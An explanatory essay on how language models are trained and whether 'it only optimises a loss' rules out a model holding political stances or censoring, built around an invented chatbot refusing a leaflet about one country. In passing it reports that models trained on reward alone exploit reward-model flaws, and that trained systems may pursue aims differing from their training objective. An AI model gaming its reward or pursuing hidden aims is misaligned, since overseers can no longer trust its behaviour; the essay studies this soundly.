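# Whether a language model can hold a stance or censor, if it only optimises a loss

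## How a language model is trained, and the argument that it can have no politics

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar chatbots each have one at their core. Some users who ask these chatbots political questions come away accusing them of bias or censorship. A common reply is that these words don't apply to a language model because it is only mathematics. On this view, developers trained the model to make one number small, and it can no more hold or suppress an opinion than a pocket calculator can. Judging this reply takes some knowledge of how training works and some philosophy, since the reply depends on what opinions and censorship are.

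An invented case helps to keep the discussion concrete. A user asks a chatbot for a one-page leaflet criticising the government of country A, and a competent leaflet appears. The user sends the same request again with the name of country B in place of country A. This time the chatbot returns two polite sentences to the effect that it cannot help with material of this kind. The two governments have similar records, and the two requests differ only in the name. Was the second reply a political act, and if so, whose? (How often real chatbots refuse such requests, and for which countries, is a matter for measurement.)

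### Prediction and loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. As Millière and Buckner (2026) outline in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the model is a network of simple units arranged in layers, and each connection between units has a number called its weight. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds them up, and passes a result to the next layer. The network's final output is the probability, for each token in the vocabulary, that it comes next. After "To be or not to", for example, the model might give "be" the highest probability.

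Each run of the model gives probabilities for only the next token. To produce a leaflet, a surrounding program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this several hundred times. The program usually picks partly at random, so the same request can produce a leaflet on one attempt and a refusal on the next. A claim about how a model responds to a request is therefore a claim about how often it responds that way.

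The weights start out as random numbers, and training sets them. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the model runs over an enormous collection of web pages, books, articles and code. At each position the training program looks up the token that really came next and checks what probability the model gave it. The loss for that token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability:

loss = −ln(p)

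The loss is 0.22 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.8, and 1.61 if it gave that token only 0.2. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. For a longer text the losses add up, as in Lambert's formula for language modelling (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). This is because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, and a logarithm turns a product into a sum. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 have a joint probability of 0.16, and −ln(0.16) is 1.83, which is 0.22 plus 1.61.

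An optimisation algorithm then works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this over the whole collection. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), an Allen Institute for AI report that documents every stage of a training run, puts the first stage at up to 5.9 trillion tokens. After training, the developers fix the weights, and the model answers users without anyone computing a loss.

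The formula contains no term for truth, fairness or the merits of governments. A token counts as correct only if it comes next in the passage. If the collection holds thousands of pamphlets against the government of country A and hardly any against the government of country B, training will make the model more fluent at criticising A than B, although the formula is the same for both.

### From a predictor of text to an assistant

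A language model that has only been pre-trained continues text and is not yet a chatbot. Lambert illustrates this by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model fresh from pre-training, an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush, then adds text about the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, an executive order on faith-based organisations and the calendar for 2009, like a scraped web page. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through post-training, answers the same prompt with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

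Post-training begins with imitation. People write requests together with good answers, and the model trains on these with the same next-token loss as before. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) established this approach with the InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors and used written examples for about 13,000 prompts. Imitation can teach a model to refuse a request as easily as to fulfil it. If the example answers to some type of request open with an apology, the first word of an apology is the "correct" next token after such requests, and training raises its probability.

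People can choose the better of two answers faster than they can write a good one, so the next step uses ratings. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked them to rank the answers. Each ranking yields between 6 pairs (for four answers) and 36 (for nine). The researchers used these pairs to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single numerical score.

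The link between scores and choices is a formula from the statistics of comparison, the Bradley–Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, sets out for this use. Call the scores of two answers rA and rB. The probability that a rater prefers A is e^rA divided by the sum of e^rA and e^rB. Dividing top and bottom by e^rA gives the more convenient form:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

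Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 2 points for A gives 0.88, and a deficit of 2 points gives 0.12. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. The difference is also the natural logarithm of the odds, so with a lead of 2 points the odds in favour of A are e², or about 7.4 to 1.

The reward model has its own loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability its scores gave to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other answer, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The calculation is the same as in next-token prediction, except that the model is predicting a paid rater's judgement instead of an author's next word. In the leaflet case, raters might have seen a leaflet against country B next to a polite refusal and picked the refusal often enough for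 its score to settle 2 points higher. This could happen without anyone writing down a rule about country B.

In the last step, the model generates answers to new prompts (about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the model's probabilities moved away from those it had after the imitation stage, because a model trained on the score alone ends up exploiting flaws in the reward model. Maximising a score is equivalent to minimising its negative, so the phrase "it only optimises a loss" covers this step as well as pre-training.

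Developers have since varied this method. In direct preference optimisation, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, trainers drop the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the pairs. Lambert describes current post-training as a mixture of imitation, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. Ettinger and colleagues used all three for Olmo 3. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the Olmo 3 family's post-training data at 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the 5.93 trillion used in pre-training. The gap in training time is narrower, since the largest version took about 47 days for the base model and 9 for post-training. Lambert expects post-training's share of computing power to keep growing.

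A small share of the training can still change a model's behaviour a great deal. Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those from its predecessor, GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

Ouyang and colleagues openly described whose preferences they had trained into their models. Their contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts. The researchers wrote that the resulting models matched the stated preferences of a specific group, not "human values" in general. When contractors evaluated the finished models, they filled in a form for each answer, with separate boxes for whether it expressed an opinion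 and whether it expressed a moral judgement.

InstructGPT might well have written both leaflets. During training, its makers prioritised helping the user, even when a request was potentially harmful, and left training it to refuse for later work. They noted that the same technique could be used for that.

### Rules, instructions and filters

Besides using examples and ratings, developers write rules to shape what a chatbot produces. Some of these rules affect the model through the raters. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, told their contractors to reward humility about what one knows, and the finished model hedged unnecessarily. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. The researchers suspected that their instruction was part of the cause. Developers may also give a written set of principles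 to another model, which then compares answers in place of human raters.

System instructions work differently, because they do not change the weights. They are text that a chatbot's operator places before whatever the user types. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) describes an early, simple version. When the user types a question about Rwanda's southern neighbour, the program invisibly puts a short script before it. The script introduces a conversation between a human and "a clever and knowledgeable AI agent" and shows a few sample questions with answers. The model then continues the script. An operator could bring about the refusal in the leaflet case within minutes by adding a line that forbids campaign material about country B, and could undo it just as quickly.

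Filters are separate programs that may check the user's request for certain words or topics before it reaches the model, or check the answer before the user sees it. Ouyang and colleagues list earlier attempts to make chatbots safer, including blocking particular words during generation and using a second, usually smaller, model to steer the first. With a filter on the output, the language model may have produced a complete leaflet against country B, which the filter then replaced with a stock apology. Developers can also filter much earlier, by removing documents from the pre-training collection so that the model is never trained on them.

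A user may see the same refusal, word for word, whether it comes from a rater's habit of choosing the cautious answer or from text that an operator typed into a settings page.

### Four things that people call "the model"

It is hard to say who refused the leaflet, partly because "the model" has several meanings. Strictly, it is a mathematical function that takes in tokens and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Shanahan calls this the "bare-bones" model and stresses in a later clarification, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), that it does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system. Post-training changes the weights and so the probabilities, but the result is still a function of this type. At this level, one can report only that a headline has a high probability after the text of the first request, and the opening of an apology has a high probability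 after the text of the second.

People also use the word for the character who seems to be talking. Post-training raises the probability of text in the voice of one recurring character, the assistant persona, who is courteous, says "I" and offers help. In a reply such as "I can't help with that", the "I" refers to this character, if it refers to anything.

The deployed system is the product people use. Shanahan describes its simplest form as two loops around the function. The inner loop draws one token after another until the reply is complete, and the outer loop alternates between the user's messages and the replies. Commercial products add system instructions, filters and often search tools. ChatGPT is one such system, and Shanahan says it is now common, and confusing, to use "large language model" for both these systems and the function inside them.

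Finally, "the model" can loosely mean the company. Someone who complains that a chatbot "won't criticise country B" may well be thinking of a decision by its maker. This usage matters because a company has managers, policies and commercial interests in particular countries, and can clearly act politically.

The leaflet case shows how these meanings differ. If a filter intercepted the finished text, the function generated a leaflet and the deployed system withheld it. If the refusal came from post-training, the function itself made the apology probable, the persona "speaks" it, and no other part of the product need have been involved.

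### The argument in premises

With these distinctions in place, the reply that a chatbot is "only mathematics" can take the form of an argument:

1. A language model only optimises a loss.
2. Whatever does only that has no beliefs, values or aims.
3. Holding a stance requires beliefs or values, and censoring requires an aim to suppress.
4. So a language model neither holds a stance nor censors.
5. Moral and political terms apply only to what can do one or the other.

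Line 4 follows from lines 1 to 3. Lines 4 and 5 together imply the conclusion that people want from the argument, which is that calling a language model partisan or censorious is a category mistake, like calling a thermometer pessimistic.

The first premise is usually stated as a slogan. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) records two versions, that a model is "just doing matrix multiplication", which describes the arithmetic inside the network, and that it is "just predicting the next token", which describes the task. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Downes, Forber and Grzankowski, 2024) rejects both, but points out that a sufficiently hard-nosed reader could move from the second to the first and say that models only crunch numbers. Shanahan's earlier paper seems to endorse the premise plainly, stating that a bare-bones model does not "really" know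 anything because all it does "at a fundamental level" is predict sequences. In 2024 he wrote that readers had taken this as a claim about the nature of such systems, when he had meant only to urge care with words such as "belief".

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Together, the two premises lead to what Grzankowski and colleagues call deflationism, at least about beliefs, values and aims. Deflationism is the view that no attribution of mental states to language models is correct, while inflationism is the view that some are. Their paper distinguishes two ways in which people argue for deflationism from a model's workings or training. The first is that mental states are superfluous, because the weights and the training that set them already account for the refusal about country B, and adding "and it favours B's government" explains nothing further. The second is that the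 system's history rules out mental states. The paper takes a well-known example from 2021 work by Emily Bender and co-authors, which argues that a model's text cannot rest on an intention to communicate because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. A system without communicative intentions could hardly intend to keep information from a reader. Both arguments leave open whether training could itself give a model aims.

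The third premise concerns what "stance" and "censor" mean. A stance is a position on a disputed question that its holder keeps to and acts on, though philosophers disagree about what else it takes. Most people would say that a parrot taught to squawk a party slogan has no position on that party. The claim about censorship appeals to a similar intuition. If a printing press jams on the page about country B, readers don't get the page, but nobody would say that the press censored it. An official who removes the page to keep it from readers has plainly censored it.

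Line 5 extends the point from these two activities to terms of criticism such as "partisan", "cowardly", "complicit" and "unjust". People ordinarily direct these terms at someone who could have taken another side or let the text through. If a flood destroys the houses of the poor and spares those of the rich, calling the water unjust adds nothing to the description of the disaster.

Someone who defends the argument can still accept that a model's outputs have a slant, meaning a measurable tendency to favour one side, because a slant is a statistical property that even a loaded die has. They can accept that the user in the leaflet case met suppression, if that word covers withholding content for any reason. They can also accept that people involved in making the model acted politically, perhaps the contractor who preferred the refusal, the employee who drafted the rule, or the manager who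 approved a filter with sales in country B in mind. The argument is only about the model, which its first premise defines as the function from text to probabilities. The user who complains about the missing leaflet is usually thinking of the whole product, or of the polite character who refused the request.

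## Whether "it only optimises a loss" rules anything out

The argument that a chatbot can have no politics starts from two claims. The first is that a language model only optimises a loss, and the second is that anything that only optimises a loss has no beliefs, values or aims. "It optimises a loss" could describe the training, the finished program or the program's whole history, and the case for the second claim depends on which of these is meant.

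### Who does the optimising

In training, the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights does the optimising, rather than the model itself.

When a user later asks for a leaflet, the weights are normally fixed and no part of the system is lowering a loss. There is also no way to compute a loss, because an unwritten leaflet has no real next token to compare with the model's prediction. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, makes a similar point about artificial agents in general. If an agent's training has a cut-off, the agent stops learning at that point and afterwards only selects actions. People keep learning while they act, which may be why learning and acting are easy to confuse. A developer can later train a new version on users' conversations, but that is a separate round of training.

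Taken literally, the first premise is therefore false of the chatbot that declined to criticise country B. Defenders of the premise can instead claim that the model was produced by a process that only lowered a loss. This is close to the truth, if we leave aside the people who chose the texts, wrote the examples and did the rating. The second premise must then say that no such process can produce anything with beliefs, values or aims, and nobody can establish that just by pointing out that the model came from training.

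### What training rewards and what a trained system pursues

In 2019 the AI researcher Evan Hubinger and several co-authors distinguished the objective that a training process optimises from any objective that the trained system comes to pursue. The two can differ. Similarly, a school that rewards high marks in chemistry may produce some pupils who care about chemistry and others who care only about marks, and their teachers can't tell which are which from the marks alone.

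Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, apply the distinction to language models. People wrote most of the text in a pre-training collection for reasons such as persuading, selling or complaining. A model that captures those reasons will predict the text better, so training may favour models that acquire similar aims as intermediate steps. Hussain and colleagues also cite experimental work from 2023 as evidence that networks trained on prediction already contain optimisation procedures that nobody programmed into them. However, an optimisation procedure is very different from a political aim. A model needs some way of tracking what a party newspaper's editors want to predict the newspaper well, but it can do this without sharing their aims.

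Alex Turner makes a related point about reinforcement learning in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. In his example the task is eating pizza, and such an agent would skip the pizza if it could get the reward anyway. Turner thinks trained agents will not generally come to value reward in this way. He says reward strengthens the computations that led to it, which leaves the agent with habits.

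In the leaflet case, a reward model may have scored refusals about country B 2 points higher than leaflets. A reward optimiser would refuse to write the leaflet in order to get the higher score, and would stop refusing if some other reply scored better. A model that only had a habit of refusing would continue whether or not its replies were scored. Deployed chatbots still refuse with no reward model running, which fits a habit at least as well as it fits the pursuit of a score.

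Turner added a note in 2023 limiting his claim to methods that adjust behaviour directly by trial and error. These include PPO, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to other researchers, reports that the writer Gwern has disputed the claim and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

Neither side of this dispute supports the argument. If Turner is right about chatbots, the finished model does not pursue its reward, so "it only optimises" does not describe it. If Gwern's view holds for chatbots, the finished model does pursue something, so optimisation has given it an aim, contrary to the second premise. But neither view shows that the model has an aim concerning country B, since it may only have a reliable habit of apologising after certain requests.

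### One loss, two slants

The loss gives little information about a model's politics, as an invented example shows. Suppose two collections of text both contain the words "The protest was" many times, always followed by "peaceful" or "violent". In collection 1, the next word is "peaceful" 80 per cent of the time and "violent" 20 per cent. In collection 2, the proportions are reversed. A developer trains one model on each collection.

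Call the probability that a model gives to "peaceful" q, so that "violent" gets 1 − q. On collection 1, the average loss is

0.8 × −ln(q) + 0.2 × −ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest where its rate of change with respect to q is zero. This gives 0.8/q = 0.2/(1 − q), so q = 0.8, and the model does best by matching the proportions in its collection. The loss is then 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 ≈ 0.50 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). On collection 2, the same calculation gives q = 0.2 and the same loss.

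| Probability given to "peaceful" | Average loss on collection 1 | Average loss on collection 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 1.33 | 0.50 |

Both models have minimised the same formula perfectly and reached the same loss, 0.50 nats, but they have opposite slants. The slant therefore depends on the collection each was trained on, not on the loss. Minimising a loss doesn't favour balance either. A model that gave the two words equal chances would have a loss of 0.69 nats on either collection, so training would push it away from that balance.

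The same holds for the reward model in post-training. One group of raters might prefer the refusal to the leaflet in 88 per cent of comparisons, and another might prefer the leaflet equally often. Two reward models, trained separately on each group's choices, would reach the same minimum loss, about 0.37. The first would score the refusal 2 points above the leaflet, and the second would score it 2 points below.

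None of this shows that either model holds a view about protests. A slip of paper has no views, yet one with "peaceful 0.8, violent 0.2" written on it would achieve the minimum loss on collection 1. The collections may also describe different events. If collection 1 covers a year of candlelit vigils and collection 2 a year of riots, each model is accurate about its own year but would mislead someone who asked about the other. The example shows only that minimising a loss does not guarantee that a model leans neither way.

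Suppose, more realistically, that collection 1 draws equally on two newspapers, one of which writes "peaceful" 95 per cent of the time and the other 65 per cent. The overall share is still 80 per cent, and a model that ignores the source still gets a loss of 0.50. A model that identifies the newspaper from the surrounding text can give "peaceful" a probability of 0.95 for one and 0.65 for the other, which lowers its average loss to 0.42. Training therefore favours models that can identify the source of a passage. This supports Hussain and colleagues' suggestion that prediction rewards some understanding of the people who wrote the text. It also makes it harder to attribute an opinion to the model, since the better model has two ways of describing protests and uses whichever fits the source.

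### The comparison with evolution

People who reject the phrase "just a next-token predictor" often compare training with natural selection. Hussain and colleagues joke that, by the same reasoning, human beings are "just next-child producers". The serious point is that a simple objective can produce something complicated. Evolution selected for reproduction, and it produced creatures that write constitutions and take vows of celibacy.

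In a February 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares how AIs and human brains are made. He describes the brain as the product of nested optimisation loops, with evolution as the outermost. A genome has no room for a language's vocabulary or the face of a particular mother, so evolution equipped people with ways of learning. Alexander considers predictive coding the most powerful of these. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. In his comparison, AI companies correspond to evolution and next-token prediction to predictive coding.

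Alexander concludes that the phrase "just a next-token predictor" confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system is doing. A girl adding three and three is doing arithmetic. She isn't thinking about reproduction or about predicting her teacher's next word, although selection for reproduction shaped her brain and such prediction may be partly how she learned to add. Alexander holds that the same is true of a model, and that we have to look inside it to find out what it is doing.

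His example of looking inside is a study at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, of how the model predicts where a line of text will break. To do this, the model has to keep track of how many characters the current line already contains. The researchers found that it places the counts along a coiled curve in a space of six dimensions, and compares the current count with the expected length of the line by an operation equivalent to rotating the curve. The curve avoids the need for a separate internal feature for every count, which would take 100 features for lines of 100 characters, and it is more precise than a single quantity that rises with the count. Alexander calls his grasp of the details half-hearted, but it is clear enough that the model did this plain next-token prediction task by measuring a length rather than looking up how often one token follows another.

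The comparison has limits, some of which its users acknowledge. Alexander admits that the popular version is slightly off, because reproduction belongs to the outer loop and token prediction to the inner one. The proper counterpart of reproduction would be the AI company's profit. His own version relies on predictive coding, a theory of the brain that is not established. Hussain and colleagues note that the environment in which people evolved may have been richer than any collection of online text, and that competition for resources may have encouraged aims better suited to producing thought. *Two notions of a goal* argues that evolution is an unhelpful example because people are born with few definite goals, such as suckling. They acquire the rest from feedback during their lives, so we can distinguish the feedback from the goal without mentioning evolution.

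The comparison with evolution refutes the general principle that a simple objective yields only simple, mindless products, because evolution produced people. But evolution also produced moss, so the comparison gives no reason to think that a given language model is more like a person than like moss. Hussain and colleagues accept this and say they offer no positive case for cognition in language models.

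### "It is just mathematics"

The other version of the slogan is that a finished model's refusal about country B can't be political, because the model produces it by multiplying and adding numbers, and numbers aren't political.

Hussain and colleagues call arguments of this type "Justaism", a term from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and separate two kinds. One dismisses the model because of its simple objective ("it's just a next-token predictor"), and the other because of what it is ("it's just a machine"). Someone who says "it's just a machine" may mean that thought is by definition human. The conclusion is then true only by definition, and biologists have found it useful to drop similar definitions when studying animals. In a milder version, the speaker asks for a high standard of evidence because people readily see minds in simple programs. Hussain and colleagues agree that this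 danger is real, and add that people also tend to make the opposite mistake of treating their own minds as unique.

Grzankowski and colleagues give the fullest analysis of how such arguments work. They call them debunking arguments, because each one offers to explain a model's behaviour in a way that removes the reason for crediting it with a mind. Some of these arguments make a mental state superfluous and others rule it out, and either kind can start from the model's training or from its workings. This gives four combinations, with the paper's examples in brief:

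| Starting point | The mental state is superfluous | The system could not have the mental state |
|---|---|---|
| How the model was trained | A chatbot's talk of its feelings is no evidence of feelings, because it trained on people's descriptions of theirs. | Fluent text is no evidence of understanding, because understanding requires a history of communicating with others. |
| How the model works | A chatbot's assertions are no evidence of beliefs, because next-token prediction accounts for them. | A model that avoids "pain" in a game feels none, because it only multiplies matrices and pain requires a body. |

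Two of the four authors, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, work at Google, which makes the Gemini chatbots. Their paper reports no new data, so readers can check each step of its argument without taking their word for it.

According to Grzankowski and colleagues, an argument in the "superfluous" column must meet two conditions to succeed. The first, which they call competition, is that accepting the debunking explanation means rejecting the mental one. The second, which they call better explanation, is that the debunking explanation is the better of the two.

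The argument that a language model is "just mathematics" assumes that a mathematical explanation of behaviour competes with a mental one. When a delegate walks out of a conference, a physiologist could in principle trace the nerve signals that moved her legs, and a colleague could say that she was angry about the vote. These explanations don't conflict. Anyone who thinks that matrix multiplication rules out beliefs must explain why nerve signals don't. Some philosophers accept that physical causes exclude mental ones in people too, but then the argument applies equally to people and no longer singles out machines.

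The objection that a model "is just predicting the next token" has a similar problem. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of a text that breaks off after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". Predicting the next word is also a small exercise in logic. Training includes many such exercises, and a particular model may have learned to reason from them or found a shortcut. Political text contains them too. To predict the last sentence of an editorial, it helps to work out what its writer would conclude from the facts in the earlier paragraphs.

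Debunkers usually argue that their explanation is better because it is simpler, since it doesn't assume minds where none are needed. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that simplicity decides between two explanations only if they are otherwise equally good, and that these are not. "It multiplies matrices" is true whatever a model writes, so it can't be used to predict what the model will write next. In one test of understanding others' beliefs, a child watches a doll, Sally, put a marble in a basket and leave. Another doll, Anne, then moves the marble to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. If a model passes because it can keep track of what others believe, it should also pass quite different tests of the same ability. That prediction could turn out false, so this explanation is informative, unlike the one about matrices.

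Debunkers may reply that they predict the model will fail when the wording changes. But that prediction comes from the hypothesis that the model has learned a superficial pattern, not from the fact that it multiplies matrices or predicts tokens, since a model that does those things could either succeed or fail.

*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* illustrates the loss of information with two imaginary systems, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so "it predicts tokens" doesn't explain why the first is good on pitchers of the 1970s and hopeless on whisking eggs. The paper also explains why "it just crunches numbers" is too reductive. Developers adjusted the weights for predicting words, so predicting words is part of what the system is for. By the same reasoning, if developers then adjust it for giving advice, they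 change what it is for again. The paper compares this with Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers added colours and moulds for children. WD-40 is still a water displacer, although many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers never reformulated it for that purpose.

Pre-training rewards a model for predicting tokens. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to conclude from this that the model can only predict tokens. They object that the inference ignores post-training and treats the training objective as a full account of what the model does.

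Matrix multiplication produced both the leaflet attacking country A and the apology about country B, so it cannot explain why the model treated the two requests differently. One possible explanation is that raters preferred refusals when the request named country B, which suggests that the model might also refuse to write a poem against country B's government. Another is that the model favours country B's government, which leads to some of the same predictions. A debunker who denies that the model has a stance therefore needs a specific account of its training, because the mathematics is the same under both explanations.

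Refuting a bad argument against machine minds does not show that machines have minds. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) also reject arguments from low-level computational detail, which they call the "Just an X" fallacy, but they further claim that systems such as ChatGPT have understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions in full. As Millière and Buckner summarise it, their argument starts from everyday description. People say literally that ChatGPT answers questions, and answering involves beliefs and intentions, so anyone who accepts the description has reason to accept the rest. A sceptic can reject the first step by saying that ChatGPT answers questions only in the sense that a timetable does.

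### Stronger reasons to deny that models have minds

Hussain and colleagues exempt two well-known critics from their complaint about "just" claims because these critics say what the machine lacks. One is the philosopher John Searle, whose Chinese Room thought experiment of 1980 imagines a man who knows no Chinese in a closed room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows rules for matching the shapes of the characters and passes back shapes that readers of Chinese recognise as sensible answers. He does what a computer does when it runs a program, but he understands none of the messages. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. The man could send out a leaflet against country A and a polite refusal about country B without knowing that either country exists.

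The usual reply to Searle's Chinese room is that the man is only one part of a system, and the whole room might understand Chinese even though he does not. Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, thinks this largely defeats Searle's argument, since no single neuron understands language either. Searle had already answered that the man could memorise the rule book, leave the room, and still not understand a word. The comparison with neurons shows that a whole can understand when its parts do not, but not that the room does.

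According to Millière and Buckner, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because meaning connects words with something outside language and the training material contains only words. For example, a model can learn that "violent" often follows "The protest was", but its training includes no actual protests.

Some replies that Millière and Buckner survey draw on Saul Kripke's theory of names. Someone who has only overheard a foreign minister's name can refer to her while knowing nothing about her, because a chain of earlier speakers links the name to her. Words in a chatbot's reply may belong to the same chains, since they come from text that people wrote about real countries. It is an open question whether this is enough, because Kripke also required each speaker to intend the name as the previous one did. Some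 philosophers drop that requirement for language models and say that a model's words can refer although the model has no mental states. If they are right, a refusal can be about country B without anyone having a view of country B. That would show that the words have meaning, but it would not count against deflationism about beliefs.

A more ambitious reply is that post-training may give some of a model's internal states the function of tracking the world. Raters prefer accurate answers, so training on their choices favours states that help the model get facts right. The best evidence that such states can form comes from a small model trained only on lists of Othello moves. Researchers found that they could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to flip a piece, the model's next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board.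 Later work suggested that the model relied on many local rules, some of them in conflict, and had no single coherent map of the board. Othello is also a closed world with fixed rules, unlike the record of a government.

Neither Searle's argument nor Bender and Koller's relies on training lowering a loss. Searle's applies equally to a program written by hand. Bender and Koller's depends on what the training text contains, so it would apply equally to a model trained on the same text by another method. Someone defending the calculator comparison can use either argument, but "it only optimises a loss" adds nothing to them.

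Gilestro, who is generally hostile to scepticism about machine intelligence, lists the forms of it that he thinks survive the experimental evidence. One, which bears directly on opinions, is that learning to predict human discourse may produce a simulator of discourse rather than a participant in it. A good simulator of political argument can produce a speech for the government and another for the opposition, and has no reason to be on either side. Gilestro treats this as a question that evidence could settle, and asks sceptics to say in advance what evidence would change their minds.

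### Whether opinions are like reports of feelings

The most persuasive argument for the second premise may be that training on human opinions already explains why a model produces text that sounds opinionated. Debunking arguments like this sometimes work, and Grzankowski and colleagues concede that they are strongest against reports of conscious experience. Suppose a chatbot writes that it feels lonely. Its pre-training data contains a vast number of first-person descriptions of loneliness, and training on them is plausibly a complete explanation of the sentence. This explanation also competes with the idea that the chatbot is lonely. A person's report of loneliness is good evidence because we suppose that the feeling helped to cause it, but training was plausibly enough to cause the chatbot's report.

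A model needs no opinion of its own to write "The protest was violent", because its training text is full of opinions.

Belief may require less than conscious experience, though. Many theorists think that experience requires a closely integrated mind with emotional sensitivity and some self-awareness. Grzankowski and colleagues use one of the less demanding accounts of belief, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, on which a belief is an internal state that has content and plays the right part in causing behaviour. If training had built such a state into a model, the training would explain where the belief came from, and this would not show that the model lacked the belief. Similarly, a woman from a family of trade unionists may support strikes because of her upbringing and still have an opinion about them.

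Grzankowski and colleagues say that a system that met Fodor's conditions would have a lean but genuine kind of mental state, a position they call modest inflationism. They do not claim that Fodor's account is correct for people. They consider the objection that anyone can find beliefs in machines by choosing an easy definition of "belief", and answer that Fodor's conditions pick out a real kind of state and are not an arbitrary list. A deflationist may disagree, and whether a system that met the conditions would have genuine mental states depends largely on who is right.

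The debunking explanation is also stronger against a single remark than against a consistent pattern. The pre-training collection contains opposite opinions on almost every disputed question, and a model can imitate any of them. A remark such as "I think the protest was violent" is therefore about as weak a sign of an opinion as "I feel lonely" is of loneliness. But a chatbot might describe protests against country B's government as violent and similar protests in country A as peaceful, in news summaries, school quizzes and short stories, however the user words the request. Learning from human opinions does not predict this pattern, because people hold opinions on both sides. A debunker would need a more specific cause, such as a lopsided collection or a preference among the raters.

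Even a specific cause would not show what the training had put in place. It might have produced separate habits of wording for news summaries, quizzes and so on, which happen to share the same slant. Or it might have produced a single internal state on which all these outputs depend. Only the single state could count as a belief on Fodor's account. Millière and Buckner describe a method for telling such cases apart, using grammatical number as an example. Researchers first check whether a model's internal activity can be used to tell if the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. They then alter that part of the activity, leave the rest unchanged, and see whether the verb changes to match. For the chatbot with the slanted protests, researchers would need to find a state that differs between the two countries, alter it, and see whether the summaries, quizzes and stories all change together.

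## What it takes to hold a stance

Fodor identifies a belief with an internal state. Other philosophers define belief by what a person is disposed to do, and others start from what a speaker has to answer for. A chatbot that always describes protests against country B's government as violent may have an opinion according to one account but not another. Four cases that don't involve AI help to distinguish an opinion from several things that resemble one.

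### A leaflet, an actor, a spokesperson and a thermostat

Suppose people disagree about whether a protest in country B was violent, and a party that supports the government prints a leaflet calling it a riot. The leaflet has a slant, which you can measure by counting its loaded words. It also expresses an opinion, since calling the protest a riot takes a side. But the leaflet doesn't hold that opinion, because its wording would stay the same even if film showed that the protest was peaceful. The party's leader may hold the opinion, or nobody may, if a committee agreed on wording that none of its members believed.

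An actor in a play about the protest shouts the same words every night. He is playing a role, a pattern of speech and conduct that someone takes up for a purpose and can put down again. We would judge his politics by what he does offstage, such as how he votes or what he says when he argues with his brother, because the performance is no evidence of them.

A spokesperson for the interior ministry tells reporters that the protest was a riot, although she privately thinks it was peaceful. Like the actor, she is in a role, but she also asserts the claim. Reporters can ask for her evidence and quote her words back to her later. If her diary shows what she thinks, they can call her a liar, but it would be absurd to call the actor one.

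Holding a stance takes more than keeping to something and acting on it, because a thermostat set to 19 degrees does both. The thermostat has one response to one quantity. It can't connect the temperature with the fuel bill or consider whether 19 degrees is too warm.

A value is broader than a stance. It is a standard, such as ranking public order above freedom of assembly, that its holder applies to many decisions. Someone with that value will probably take stances on curfews and policing even if they have never heard of the protest in country B. Two people can also reach the same stance from opposite values.

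A stance concerns a single disputed question. Philosophers disagree about what keeping to a position involves and what sort of thing can do it.

### An inner state that stands for the claim

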